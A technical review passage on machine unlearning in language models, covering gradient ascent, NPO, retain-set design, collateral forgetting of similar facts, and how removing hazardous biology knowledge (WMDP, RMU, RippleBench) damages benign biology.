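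Popular facts may also need a stronger edit. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that models recall popular facts more easily and that edits to them hold less reliably under varied questions. When GPT-4 chatted with edited versions of Llama-2-7B about topics related to 50 successful edits, the edited model went back to its original answer in 38% of the conversations. If a developer responds by making a larger change to the subject's value, that larger change also affects every other question about the subject. A deletion that survives rewording could therefore damage more of the other facts about a famous museum like the Louvre than about an obscure one.

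## How unlearning by fine-tuning damages similar facts

Unlike ROME, which finds the key for a subject and writes a new value there, fine-tuning updates all the trainable weights to make the answers in the forget set less likely. This can also change any other fact that relies on those weights. The experiments in this section remove knowledge rather than replace it, unless otherwise noted.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and the retain term

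Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on an answer $y$ to a question $x$, which is $\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a forgotten answer instead, in steps of size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x_f, y_f)$$

Gradient ascent removes a fact by raising the model's loss on it. This loss has no upper limit, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after the model has lost the fact, which probably explains why gradient ascent scored zero on both the removed and the kept facts in Li and colleagues' comparison.

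Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta h\big), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x_f)}{\pi_0(y_f \mid x_f)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Differentiating shows that a step on this loss is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(\beta h)$. The multiplier starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally.

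The multiplier shrinks faster when $\beta$ is larger. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer's probability has dropped to a thousandth of its original value, the multiplier is down to 0.2% of its starting value, so unlearning has almost stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Dahal and colleagues use, the multiplier is still at 67% after the same drop, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent for a long time.

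Neither loss mentions the facts that should stay. Most fine-tuning methods add a retain term for them, as *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

### Why similar facts suffer more

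Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on the forgotten fact and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on a retained one. A gradient-ascent step changes the weights by $\eta g_f$. Expanding the retained fact's loss around the current weights gives the relation that Kim and colleagues applied to whole forget and retain sets:

$$\ell_r(\theta + \eta g_f) = \ell_r(\theta) + \eta \, \langle g_r, g_f \rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

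When a gradient ascent step raises the loss on a removed fact, the loss on a retained fact changes, to first order, in proportion to the inner product of the two losses' gradients. The step makes the retained fact's correct answer less likely if the inner product is positive and more likely if it is negative, and has no first-order effect if it is zero.

The table illustrates what this means for the retain term in a model with only two weights, using invented gradients and a step size of 0.1.

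| Fact | Gradient | Change in loss after one plain step | After ten steps that protect the British Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Louvre, city, Paris), to be removed | (1, 1) | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| (British Museum, city, London) | (1, 0.5) | +0.15 | 0 |
| (Louvre, year of opening, 1793) | (0, 1) | +0.10 | +0.40 |

Adding the British Museum to the retain set with $\lambda = 1.2$ changes the step's direction from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 1) - 1.2 \times (1, 0.5) = (-0.2, 0.4)$. This direction doesn't affect the loss on the British Museum, but it raises the loss on the Louvre's city by only 0.02 per step. If the gradients stay the same, forgetting the city as much as one step did without the retain term takes ten steps, which raise the loss on the opening year four times as much as that one step did. Protecting one neighbouring fact can therefore shift the damage to another that isn't in the retain set.

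*Machine Unlearning under Retain–Forget Entanglement* uses a similar idea in two phases. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on less related retained examples, and the second uses gradient projection to limit the damage to closely related ones.

The form of the gradient suggests which facts overlap. For one weight matrix at one token, the gradient is $e k^\top$, where $k$ is the matrix's input and $e$ is the error signal that training sends back to its output. The inner product for two facts is then

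$$\langle e_f k_f^\top,\; e_r k_r^\top \rangle = \langle e_f, e_r \rangle \, \langle k_f, k_r \rangle$$

Two questions about the Louvre have the same input at the museum's name, but their error signals can differ if one answer is a city and the other a year. Questions about the cities of two different museums have similar inputs at their final words and need similar kinds of answers. Fine-tuning can therefore put at risk both facts that share the removed fact's subject and facts that share its relation. Which group is damaged more depends on the total overlap with the removed fact, summed over all tokens and layers.

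Two studies of edits that replace facts used similarity to predict how far a change spreads. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, from 2024, introduced GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and a related one. Higher GradSim correlated with more success at updating the related facts that should change with the edit. These updates are ripple effects as RippleEdits defines them, so the spread is desirable in this study. The formula above doesn't distinguish desirable spread from damage, and a method that reduced all overlap would prevent both.

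*The Missing Piece in Model Editing*, also from 2024, used a graph of facts to trace the effects of edits in the model's latent space, the space of its internal vectors. It found hidden side effects with every editing method it tested. A list of neighbours taken from a knowledge graph can therefore miss some of the facts at risk.

### Collateral forgetting in linear models

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, studied models simple enough to solve exactly and proved how the damage depends on similarity. They compared the unlearned model with a retrained one.

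Their first proposition covers gradient ascent on a single example in linear regression. It assumes that there are more examples than features ($n > d$), that the features follow a normal distribution, and that each target is a linear function of them plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $x_f$ be the features of the forgotten example and $x_q$ those of a retained one. After $T$ steps, the expected squared error on the retained example exceeds that of the retrained model by about

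$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{(\rho^T - 1)^2}{\|x_f\|^4} \, \langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2, \qquad \rho = 1 + 2\eta \|x_f\|^2$$

The formula omits a remainder of order $1/n$, which becomes negligible with many examples. Only the inner product depends on the retained example, so the damage grows with the square of that example's similarity to the forgotten one. If all the feature vectors have length 1, a retained example with similarity 0.9 is damaged nine times as much as one with similarity 0.3.

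In the proof, each step multiplies the model's error on the forgotten example by $\rho$ and adds $2\eta \langle x_q, x_f \rangle$ times that error's current value to the error on the retained example. The damage therefore accelerates. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\|x_f\| = 1$, the damage is about 13 times as large after 20 steps as after 10.

The square is consistent with the first-order formula, in which a negative inner product reduces the loss. In a model fitted to many examples, the errors on two of them are almost uncorrelated, so the first-order gains and losses cancel on average and leave only the squared term.

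The second proposition concerns random labelling in logistic regression, where each example has a yes-or-no label and the model's score (its logit) is $\langle \theta, x \rangle$. Every step trains the model on coin-flip labels for the forget set. The proposition assumes at least as many features as examples, with linearly independent examples, and that the original and retrained models give the same scores on all retained examples. Let $X_F$ hold the forgotten examples as rows, $z_t^{(F)}$ the model's scores on them after $t$ steps and $z_0^{(q)}$ its original score on the retained example. Then

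$$\langle \theta_T, x_q \rangle - \langle \theta_{\text{retrain}}, x_q \rangle = (\Gamma - 1)\, z_0^{(q)} + \alpha_q^\top \big( z_T^{(F)} - \Gamma z_0^{(F)} \big), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1} X_F x_q$$

The number $\Gamma$ measures how much weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, has shrunk them in total. Without weight decay, $\Gamma$ is 1 and the first term disappears. What remains is the change in the scores on the forget set, passed on to the retained example according to how much of $x_q$ lies in the directions of the forgotten examples. For a single forgotten example, the share passed on is

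$$\frac{\langle x_q, x_f \rangle}{\langle x_f, x_f \rangle}$$

which has the same form as the fraction of a ROME edit that another input receives when $C$ is the identity matrix. In both cases the change at the target reaches other inputs in proportion to their similarity to it.

If random labelling runs for long enough with weight decay and suitably shrinking step sizes, all the model's scores go to zero, and it gives every example a 50% chance of either label. Running it for longer therefore doesn't bring the model closer to a retrained one.

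The third proposition covers the case where ordinary training on the whole retain set is added. As weight decay approaches zero, the model again matches the retrained one on every retained example, but not on new examples. If $X_R$ holds the retained examples and a new example is $x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$, the model's score on it differs from the retrained model's by $-\langle \theta_{\text{retrain}}, X_F^\top v_F \rangle$. This part assumes that the retrained model has the smallest-norm weights that fit the retained examples.

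Suppose the only retained example is $(1, 0)$ with a score of 2, and the forgotten one is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The retrained model gives a new example halfway between them a score of 1.6, or a probability of 83%. After random labelling and training on the retained example, the new example's score is 1.0 and its probability 73%, though the retained example still scores exactly 2. An evaluation that reuses the retain set's training questions would show no damage.

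### From linear models to neural networks

All three propositions assume fixed features, but a neural network learns its features, and unlearning can change them. Dolgova and Stich therefore ran experiments with image classifiers, though not language models. In one, they removed half or 90% of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and checked whether the network still recognised the other couches. This resembles fact-level removal more than deleting a whole class would, because some couches are removed while others are kept.

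The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted images affected the weights and reverses that effect.

| Method | All retained images, half of couches deleted | Retained couches, half deleted | Retained couches, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 32.4 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 68.0 |
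| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 75.6 |

After influence unlearning was used to delete half the couch images, the model forgot a quarter of the remaining ones, even though it performed almost perfectly on retained images overall. Across all classes, performance also fell more on retained images that were more similar to the deleted ones, as the theory predicts.

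Dolgova and Stich replace random labels with predictions from a local teacher, a small network trained on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones. Random labels are a poor target because a model retrained without the deleted images wouldn't label a deleted image of a couch at random. Its label would depend on what it learned from the remaining images, and the local teacher's predictions are meant to approximate that label. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent.

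The teacher had to be trained on images similar to the deleted ones. When half the couch images were deleted, a model retrained without them still recognised 47% of them, and the model with a local teacher recognised 53%. With a teacher trained on randomly chosen images, the model recognised only 20%, so it had forgotten more than retraining would have removed. The equivalent for a language model would be to train it towards the answers that a model without the fact would give, which are rarely the same refusal every time.

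Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of the same pattern in language models. Their paper, *What Should LLMs Forget*, used RWKU, a benchmark for removing what a model knows about famous people. Word overlap with the model's original answers fell more for retained examples whose internal vectors were closer to the forget set. The study removed knowledge of whole entities, so the retained examples concerned other people.

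### Which facts belong in the retain set

The retain set determines which facts the extra training protects. Before 2025, researchers mostly built it from facts about people in the target's profession or people closely connected to the target. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compared these with a third group, questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set.

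| Neighbours of J. K. Rowling | Example | How Chang and Lee chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? | people with the same profession |
| Connected entity | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? | people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's and back |
| Similar syntax | When was Nelson Mandela born? | questions with the structure of a forgotten question |

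To find questions with similar syntax, they replaced names, dates and organisations with placeholders, then counted the edits needed to turn one question into another (the Levenshtein distance). If $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions, their similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distance}(s_1', s_2')}{\max(\text{length}(s_1'), \text{length}(s_2'))}$$

Chang and Lee grouped similar questions from the forget set. Questions that differ only in the name, such as "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?", have a similarity of 1. For each group of at least three questions, they put new entities into the group's pattern. The targets were ten prominent real people and, separately, fictitious authors from TOFU. For the real people, they kept only questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

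Performance dropped most on the syntactically similar questions, and dropped even more when those questions also concerned a connected person or someone in the same profession. When used as a retain set, the syntactically similar questions protected their own group better than the alternative retain sets did, and protected the other groups at least as well.

Many of these questions are about same-relation facts. For example, "When was X born?" keeps both the relation and the wording, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. Chang and Lee report that paraphrase experiments and a gradient analysis also point to syntax. If so, someone who removes the Louvre's city should add questions about other museums' cities to the retain set, with exactly the same wording as the forget set. The study did not test facts like the Louvre's opening year, because it removed whole entities, which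 left no same-subject facts to keep.

Retain sets can take a lot of work to build. *Opt-Out* (2024) introduced a dataset for removing 20 real entities. It contains 90,954 retain examples about 144 neighbouring entities, or more than 4,500 for each entity removed. *CURaTE* (2026), which proposes a method without a retain set, lists retain set sizes from 150 to 3,800 on four benchmarks and notes that collecting enough good examples takes time.

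There is no sign that a larger set of general text reliably protects nearby facts. *RA²* (2026) cut a set of 500 general WikiText passages to 25 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed (56.6% and 56.0%). One measure of knowledge close to the removed material rose from 41.8% to 51.8%, while another fell from 56.3% to 48.4%. The results for sizes in between went up and down, so much of this may be noise.

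### Anchoring neighbours in a knowledge graph

Dahal and colleagues built GONE to test the removal of single facts, including whether other facts about the same subject survive. Its triples come from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. For example, a model might have to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize but retain that he was born in Germany.

GONE chooses retained facts whose relation is of a different type from the target's and whose object is more than three links from the target's object. The objects of any two facts about Einstein are only two links apart through Einstein, so this rule presumably ignores that route. The rule also makes the test easier because it excludes the same-subject facts most similar to the target. GONE tests only one retained fact per target.

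Their method, NEDS, combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on ten neighbouring facts, which they call anchors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NEDS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n \big[ -\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n) \big]$$

where $w_n$ is the weight of anchor $n$. The anchors are questions about entities that are close to the subject in the graph or in meaning, while the test asks about the subject itself. NEDS therefore tests whether protecting neighbouring entities also protects same-subject facts.

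The table shows results on the Wikidata questions. The first three score columns measure forgetting as 1 minus the word overlap with the old answer, and the last measures word overlap with the right answer on same-subject facts. Higher scores are better in every column. Inverse questions ask for the subject given the object, and multi-hop questions reach the target through other facts.

| Model and method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Same-subject facts |
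|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
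| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

On Mistral, NPO and NEDS remove the target facts about equally well, except on inverse questions, where NPO does better. NEDS keeps more same-subject facts. On Llama, NEDS keeps fewer same-subject facts than NPO but removes much more of the target facts, so the comparison can't show whether the anchors helped. AlphaEdit is the only method in the table that scores below the unchanged model on same-subject facts for both Mistral and Llama. That fits the account of edits at the subject's last token, although here the edits had to remove facts.

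The scores for same-subject facts depend on more than knowledge. NPO raised Llama's score from 0.73 to 0.94 without training on these questions, perhaps by changing the form of the answers.

In another analysis, Dahal and colleagues sorted the retained facts by how similar the model's vectors for them were to its vectors for the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the right answers had an average probability of 0.75 in the most similar quarter and 0.85 in the least similar. This is the expected direction, but they don't give these quarters' probabilities before unlearning, so part of the gap may have been there already.

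In another test, up to 80% of the anchors were replaced with random, distant entities, and the same-subject score changed only from 0.88 to 0.89. However, the direct forgetting score was only 0.06 to 0.09, about the same as for the unchanged model. Unless the scale was reversed, the model had forgotten almost nothing, so the stable same-subject score is weak evidence that any facts can serve as anchors to protect others during a successful removal.

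On RWKU, NEDS reduced accuracy on the neighbours of the removed people from 90.7% to 57.7%, while NPO left it at 86.7%. NEDS also forgot more about the removed people themselves. Accuracy on them was 50.9%, compared with 69.7% for NPO. Dahal and colleagues attribute the damage to neighbours being too entangled with the target. Another likely cause is that the retain set for this benchmark contained only general questions on reasoning, truthfulness and similar skills, so nothing in the objective directly protected the neighbours.

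### Sampling nearby examples more often

Instead of choosing a few anchors, Xu and colleagues keep the whole retain set and draw its most vulnerable examples more often. Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling ranks retained examples by the distance of their internal vectors from those of the forget set, with the nearest ranked first. An example $x'$ gets the weight

$$w(x') = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x')}{\lceil \alpha |D_r| \rceil}\right)$$

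where $|D_r|$ is the size of the retain set, $\alpha$ the share of it that gets extra weight and $\beta$ the strength of the weighting. With 1,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$, the nearest example has a weight of 3.97, the fiftieth 2.5, and everything from the hundredth onwards 1. The nearest tenth then supplies about 22% of the training draws.

The distance takes the spread of the forget set into account. If $h$ is an example's vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the forget set's vectors, it is the Mahalanobis distance

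$$\sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

so a difference counts for less in directions where the forgotten examples themselves vary a lot. The method computes these distances once, before unlearning starts. On a subset of RWKU, the ranking hardly changed during training (a rank correlation of 0.998).

Sampling is one part of KARU, a method that uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals and penalise words that reveal the forgotten knowledge. Xu and colleagues added KARU's parts one at a time to Llama 3 8B, using two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table shows word overlap with the right answers, in per cent.

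| Version | Removed people (lower is better) | Neighbours (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO, adaptive sampling | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, adaptive sampling | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Adaptive sampling recovered about six points on neighbours with almost no reduction in forgetting, but the model still scored 16 to 20 points below the original. The sampling adds very little time, since a training step took 1.43 minutes with all of KARU's parts and 1.40 with the baseline method. Most of the work is in collecting a retain set that contains the vulnerable examples, because weighting can't protect facts missing from the set.

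The studies of retain sets differ in whether they can say anything about facts that share a subject with the target:

| Study | Unit of removal | Facts it trains on to keep | Tests same-subject facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Lee | whole people | other people, chosen by domain, connection or syntax | no |
| Dahal and colleagues, on GONE | single facts | neighbouring entities | yes, but only distant ones |
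| Xu and colleagues, on RWKU | whole people | retained examples, with extra weight on the nearest | no |

None of them tests the obvious way to protect the Louvre's opening year, which is to train on other facts about the Louvre.

### Facts and words that the model learned together

How a model learned a fact also affects how cleanly it can forget that fact. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, from 2025, found that it is hard to unlearn one fact from a chunk of text that contained several. Training on several paraphrases of a fact made it easier to unlearn.

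Ordinary text usually presents several facts together. An encyclopedia entry, for example, may give the Louvre's city, opening year and former use in one paragraph. But in TOFU, models learn each fact about a fictitious author from a separate question and answer. Kim and colleagues used facts learned this way when they found that unlearning harmed facts about the same author that were not meant to be removed hardly more than facts about other authors. Their result may not hold for facts that a model learned together during pretraining.

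Most of the words in a forget set have nothing to do with the target fact. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title gives the answer. Xu and colleagues found that words carrying such knowledge made up less than 10% of the model's responses on RWKU. Gradient ascent and NPO nevertheless lower the probability of the whole response. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a source of needless damage to the model's general usefulness.

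*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (NeurIPS 2025) found that unlearning by fine-tuning can also make a model suppress answers in response to ordinary words that happen to occur in the forget set. The model then gives worse answers to harmless prompts that contain those words, whatever their subject. This can happen because suppressing answers whenever a word appears lowers the loss if the word is common in the forget set and rare in the retain set. A retain set with the same everyday words and sentence patterns removes that shortcut, which may partly explain why Chang and Lee's syntactically similar questions worked so well.

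For removing the Louvre's city by fine-tuning, these findings suggest a retain set with at least three kinds of questions:

- other facts about the Louvre, such as its opening year, because training on other museums may not protect them
- the cities of other museums, in the same wording as the forget set
- unrelated questions that share the forget set's everyday words, such as "In which city was Mozart born?"

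About half the questions of each kind should be used only for testing, because a model can recover the answers it trains on and still get similar questions wrong.

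## What removing hazardous biology does to benign biology

Researchers usually remove dangerous knowledge a whole field at a time, because it is hard to list every fact that would help someone make a biological weapon. They train a model to unlearn a collection of scientific papers, then check what else it has lost. All the results below come from unlearning, not from edits that replace a fact.

### WMDP and the subjects closest to it

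*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test that later studies of hazardous knowledge build on. It has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.

The benchmark's questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, including expert-level virology, because publishing questions about weapons themselves would help attackers. General biology is further removed from weapons and should stay. Li, Pan and colleagues rely on some collateral forgetting, since unlearning the material the benchmark covers should also remove the dangerous information itself. To check this, they held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

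This plan requires removing some legitimate expertise. For instance, the questions cover research on viral vectors, which benefits gene therapy. Li, Pan and colleagues included it because they judged that wide public access to such information has little value and could do harm.

Their unlearning method, CUT, changes the model's internal vectors. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", it gives the original model two prompts, one telling it that it is a novice at the topic and one that it is an expert. Subtracting the expert vector from the novice vector gives a direction $h$. If $M_0$ and $M$ are the vectors of the original and changed models at a chosen layer, training minimises

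$$\|M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h)\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2$$

where $x_f$ is text from the forget set, $x_r$ is text from the retain set, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two terms. The first term pushes the vectors for hazardous text towards those of a novice, and the second holds the others still. Later papers cite the same work for a method called RMU, which also disturbs the vectors for hazardous text while preserving the rest.

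The results in the table are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a 10-point scale. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, unchanged | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr 7B, SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| Zephyr 7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
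| Yi 34B, unchanged | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi 34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

CUT removed about nine tenths of Zephyr's above-chance score in biology but less than a twentieth of its above-chance score on MMLU. Within MMLU, Zephyr kept its accuracy in college biology and college computer science but became much less accurate in virology and computer security.

A large loss in benign biology would barely change the average MMLU score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if two of them fell by 30 points each and the rest stayed the same, the average over subjects would fall by about one point.

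Li, Pan and colleagues blame the retain set, which was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected a retain set of biology texts, but CUT worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because this avoided reteaching the model what it was supposed to lose. The forget set adds to the problem because its papers, from the biomedical research database PubMed, contain a lot of harmless biology. The first term of the loss treats every passage in these papers alike, and the second term does little to preserve the model's knowledge of the harmless biology.

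These results date from early 2024, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses Wikitext as the retain set and scores unlearning the same way, by comparing accuracy on WMDP with average accuracy on MMLU.

### Damage at increasing distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured what happens between the two extremes of WMDP and MMLU. By "ripple effect" they mean unwanted spread. Their biology benchmark starts from WMDP and builds outwards in four steps:

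1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and names the Wikipedia topic that it tests. This produced 584 different seed topics.
2. A retrieval system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each seed.
3. Claude extracts facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. The original and the unlearned model answer the questions, and the difference in accuracy is plotted against distance from the seed.

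The result is 352,961 questions on roughly 70,000 topics. If $U(\theta, c')$ is the accuracy of the original model $\theta$ on topic $c'$, $\theta'$ is the unlearned model and $d$ the distance from the seed $c$, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss over all topics at that distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c, c') = x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big]$$

Distance can be an article's rank in the search results, or the cosine similarity between vectors that a separate model assigns to the two articles. For the seed "Influenza B virus", ranks correspond to topics like these:

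| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | influenza A virus |
| 10–50 | avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | virus-like particle |
| 250–500 | herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| above 500 | lists of films |

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods using versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that another group had unlearned and released. That group had found little loss on MMLU. On RippleBench, all eight methods lowered accuracy most near the seeds. The loss shrank with distance for nearly all of them, though how far it extended varied by method.

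| Method | How it works | Pattern of damage |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | gradient ascent with a retain term | steep, and persists at all distances |
| TAR | also trains the model to resist fine-tuning that would undo the unlearning | steep, and persists at all distances |
| ELM | trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | shrinks smoothly with distance |
| RR | sends vectors for unwanted topics in unrelated directions | little damage far from the seeds |
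| PB&J | projects the unwanted topics' directions out of the vectors | little damage far from the seeds |

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods cause "non-trivial" losses far from the target, which seems to conflict with their own observation that RR and PB&J stay close to the original model there. The distant losses from GradDiff and TAR look like general damage to the model, because articles beyond rank 500 are almost unrelated to the seed. Losses at the far end of the curve could therefore serve as a baseline. If a model loses 30 points near the seeds and 20 on unrelated articles, only 10 points are specific to neighbouring topics.

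Even this comparison has a flaw, because the unlearning covers hazardous biology as a whole while RippleBench measures distance from one seed at a time. The same article can rank third for one seed and 600th for another, and each question appears in the data nearly eight times on average, usually at several distances. If unlearning removes that article's topic because it is close to the first seed, the loss also appears at rank 600 for the second. Some of the apparent long-range damage may therefore be short-range damage from another seed. Rinberg and colleagues mention the option of counting each topic only at its smallest distance, but they averaged for simplicity. The smallest distance would better show how far the damage spreads.

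The same rank can reflect different degrees of relatedness for different subjects. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the 400th nearest may still be closely related, whereas the 50th nearest to the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off the subject. Cosine similarity avoids this problem, and Rinberg and colleagues use it for their main results. But neither measure fully separates the meanings of an ambiguous name. The nearest articles to Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used, include one on a music album of the same name and one on the colour orange.

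They also asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a seed. When one topic was among the nearest ten and the other was distant, the workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time. When both were distant, agreement fell to chance. The benchmark therefore supports claims about broad bands of distance, such as "the nearest ten articles", but not about the difference between ranks 300 and 400.

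A curve alone doesn't show whether a removal went well, because that also depends on what the developer wants to keep. Rinberg and colleagues expect large losses near the target and small ones far from it, but they deliberately don't specify the shape in between. A developer who wants to keep vaccine research would judge the same curve differently from one who would accept losing most of virology.

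The curves help in choosing between methods. ELM's curves looked nearly the same on Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model. RMU's looked the same on Llama and Zephyr, the only two families on which Rinberg and colleagues report running it. ELM's damage peaked early in training and then partly reversed, while RMU's grew steadily, so stopping early would limit the damage from RMU but could make it worse with ELM.

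### Whether removal is also too narrow

The unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench's questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. On this view, unlearning damages distant benign topics while missing questions right next to the target.

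The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A question at distance 1 comes from a Wikipedia article and may be about when scientists discovered a bacterium or which animals carry it. If a model fails an expert question about making a pathogen more dangerous but still answers these, fact-level removal has worked as intended. RippleBench doesn't label its questions as hazardous or benign, so a correct answer near the target could reflect either hazardous knowledge that the removal missed or a benign fact that it rightly left intact.

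The explanation based on wording is also doubtful for methods that train as CUT does. Li, Pan and colleagues trained on papers and assumed no access to the WMDP questions, so the training did not include the wordings that the model would have to suppress. However, the question writers had used the same papers, which could make unlearning more effective on the content of those questions than on facts from an encyclopedia.

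Part of the gap may come from the positions of the correct answers. In RippleBench, the correct answer is B for 37.6% of questions and C for 44.1%, so a damaged model that always answers C would score 44% with no knowledge of the subject. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons, because the original model is tested on the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change how often the model guesses each letter. Shuffling the answers would show whether their positions contribute to the gap.

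The gap is also much smaller when plotted against cosine similarity than against rank, since rank exaggerates small differences among the closest articles. Rewording the WMDP questions would be a more direct test, because a model that fails a question in one wording but answers it in another has not lost the fact itself.

### Knowledge holes

Multiple-choice questions may miss damage that a user would notice, because a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a coherent answer. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) had models write full answers. They call a valid question a knowledge hole if the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

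They checked for collateral forgetting in two areas. To test adjacent knowledge, they had a language model write harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. For example, if a forgotten passage describes mixing two dangerous substances, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.

Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for questions on less obviously related topics, which they call latent knowledge. They trained a second model to write questions and rewarded it when the unlearned model answered badly, with a bonus for variety. Valid questions that produced gibberish received the highest reward.

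Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows average grades and, in brackets, the share of answers with the lowest grade. For RMU, Ko and colleagues tested a model that Li, Pan and colleagues had released with hazardous biology unlearned. They used the other three methods to remove general harmful content, such as advice on drugs and weapons.

| Method | Adjacent questions, before | Adjacent questions, after | Latent questions, after | MMLU, before and after |
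|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 (0%) | 4.5 (45.7%) | 1.0 (98.7%) | 58.5%, 57.4% |
| NPO with a retain term | 7.3 (0%) | 3.7 (31.7%) | 1.2 (82.3%) | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 7.3 (0%) | 2.3 (75.2%) | 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5%, 51.6% |
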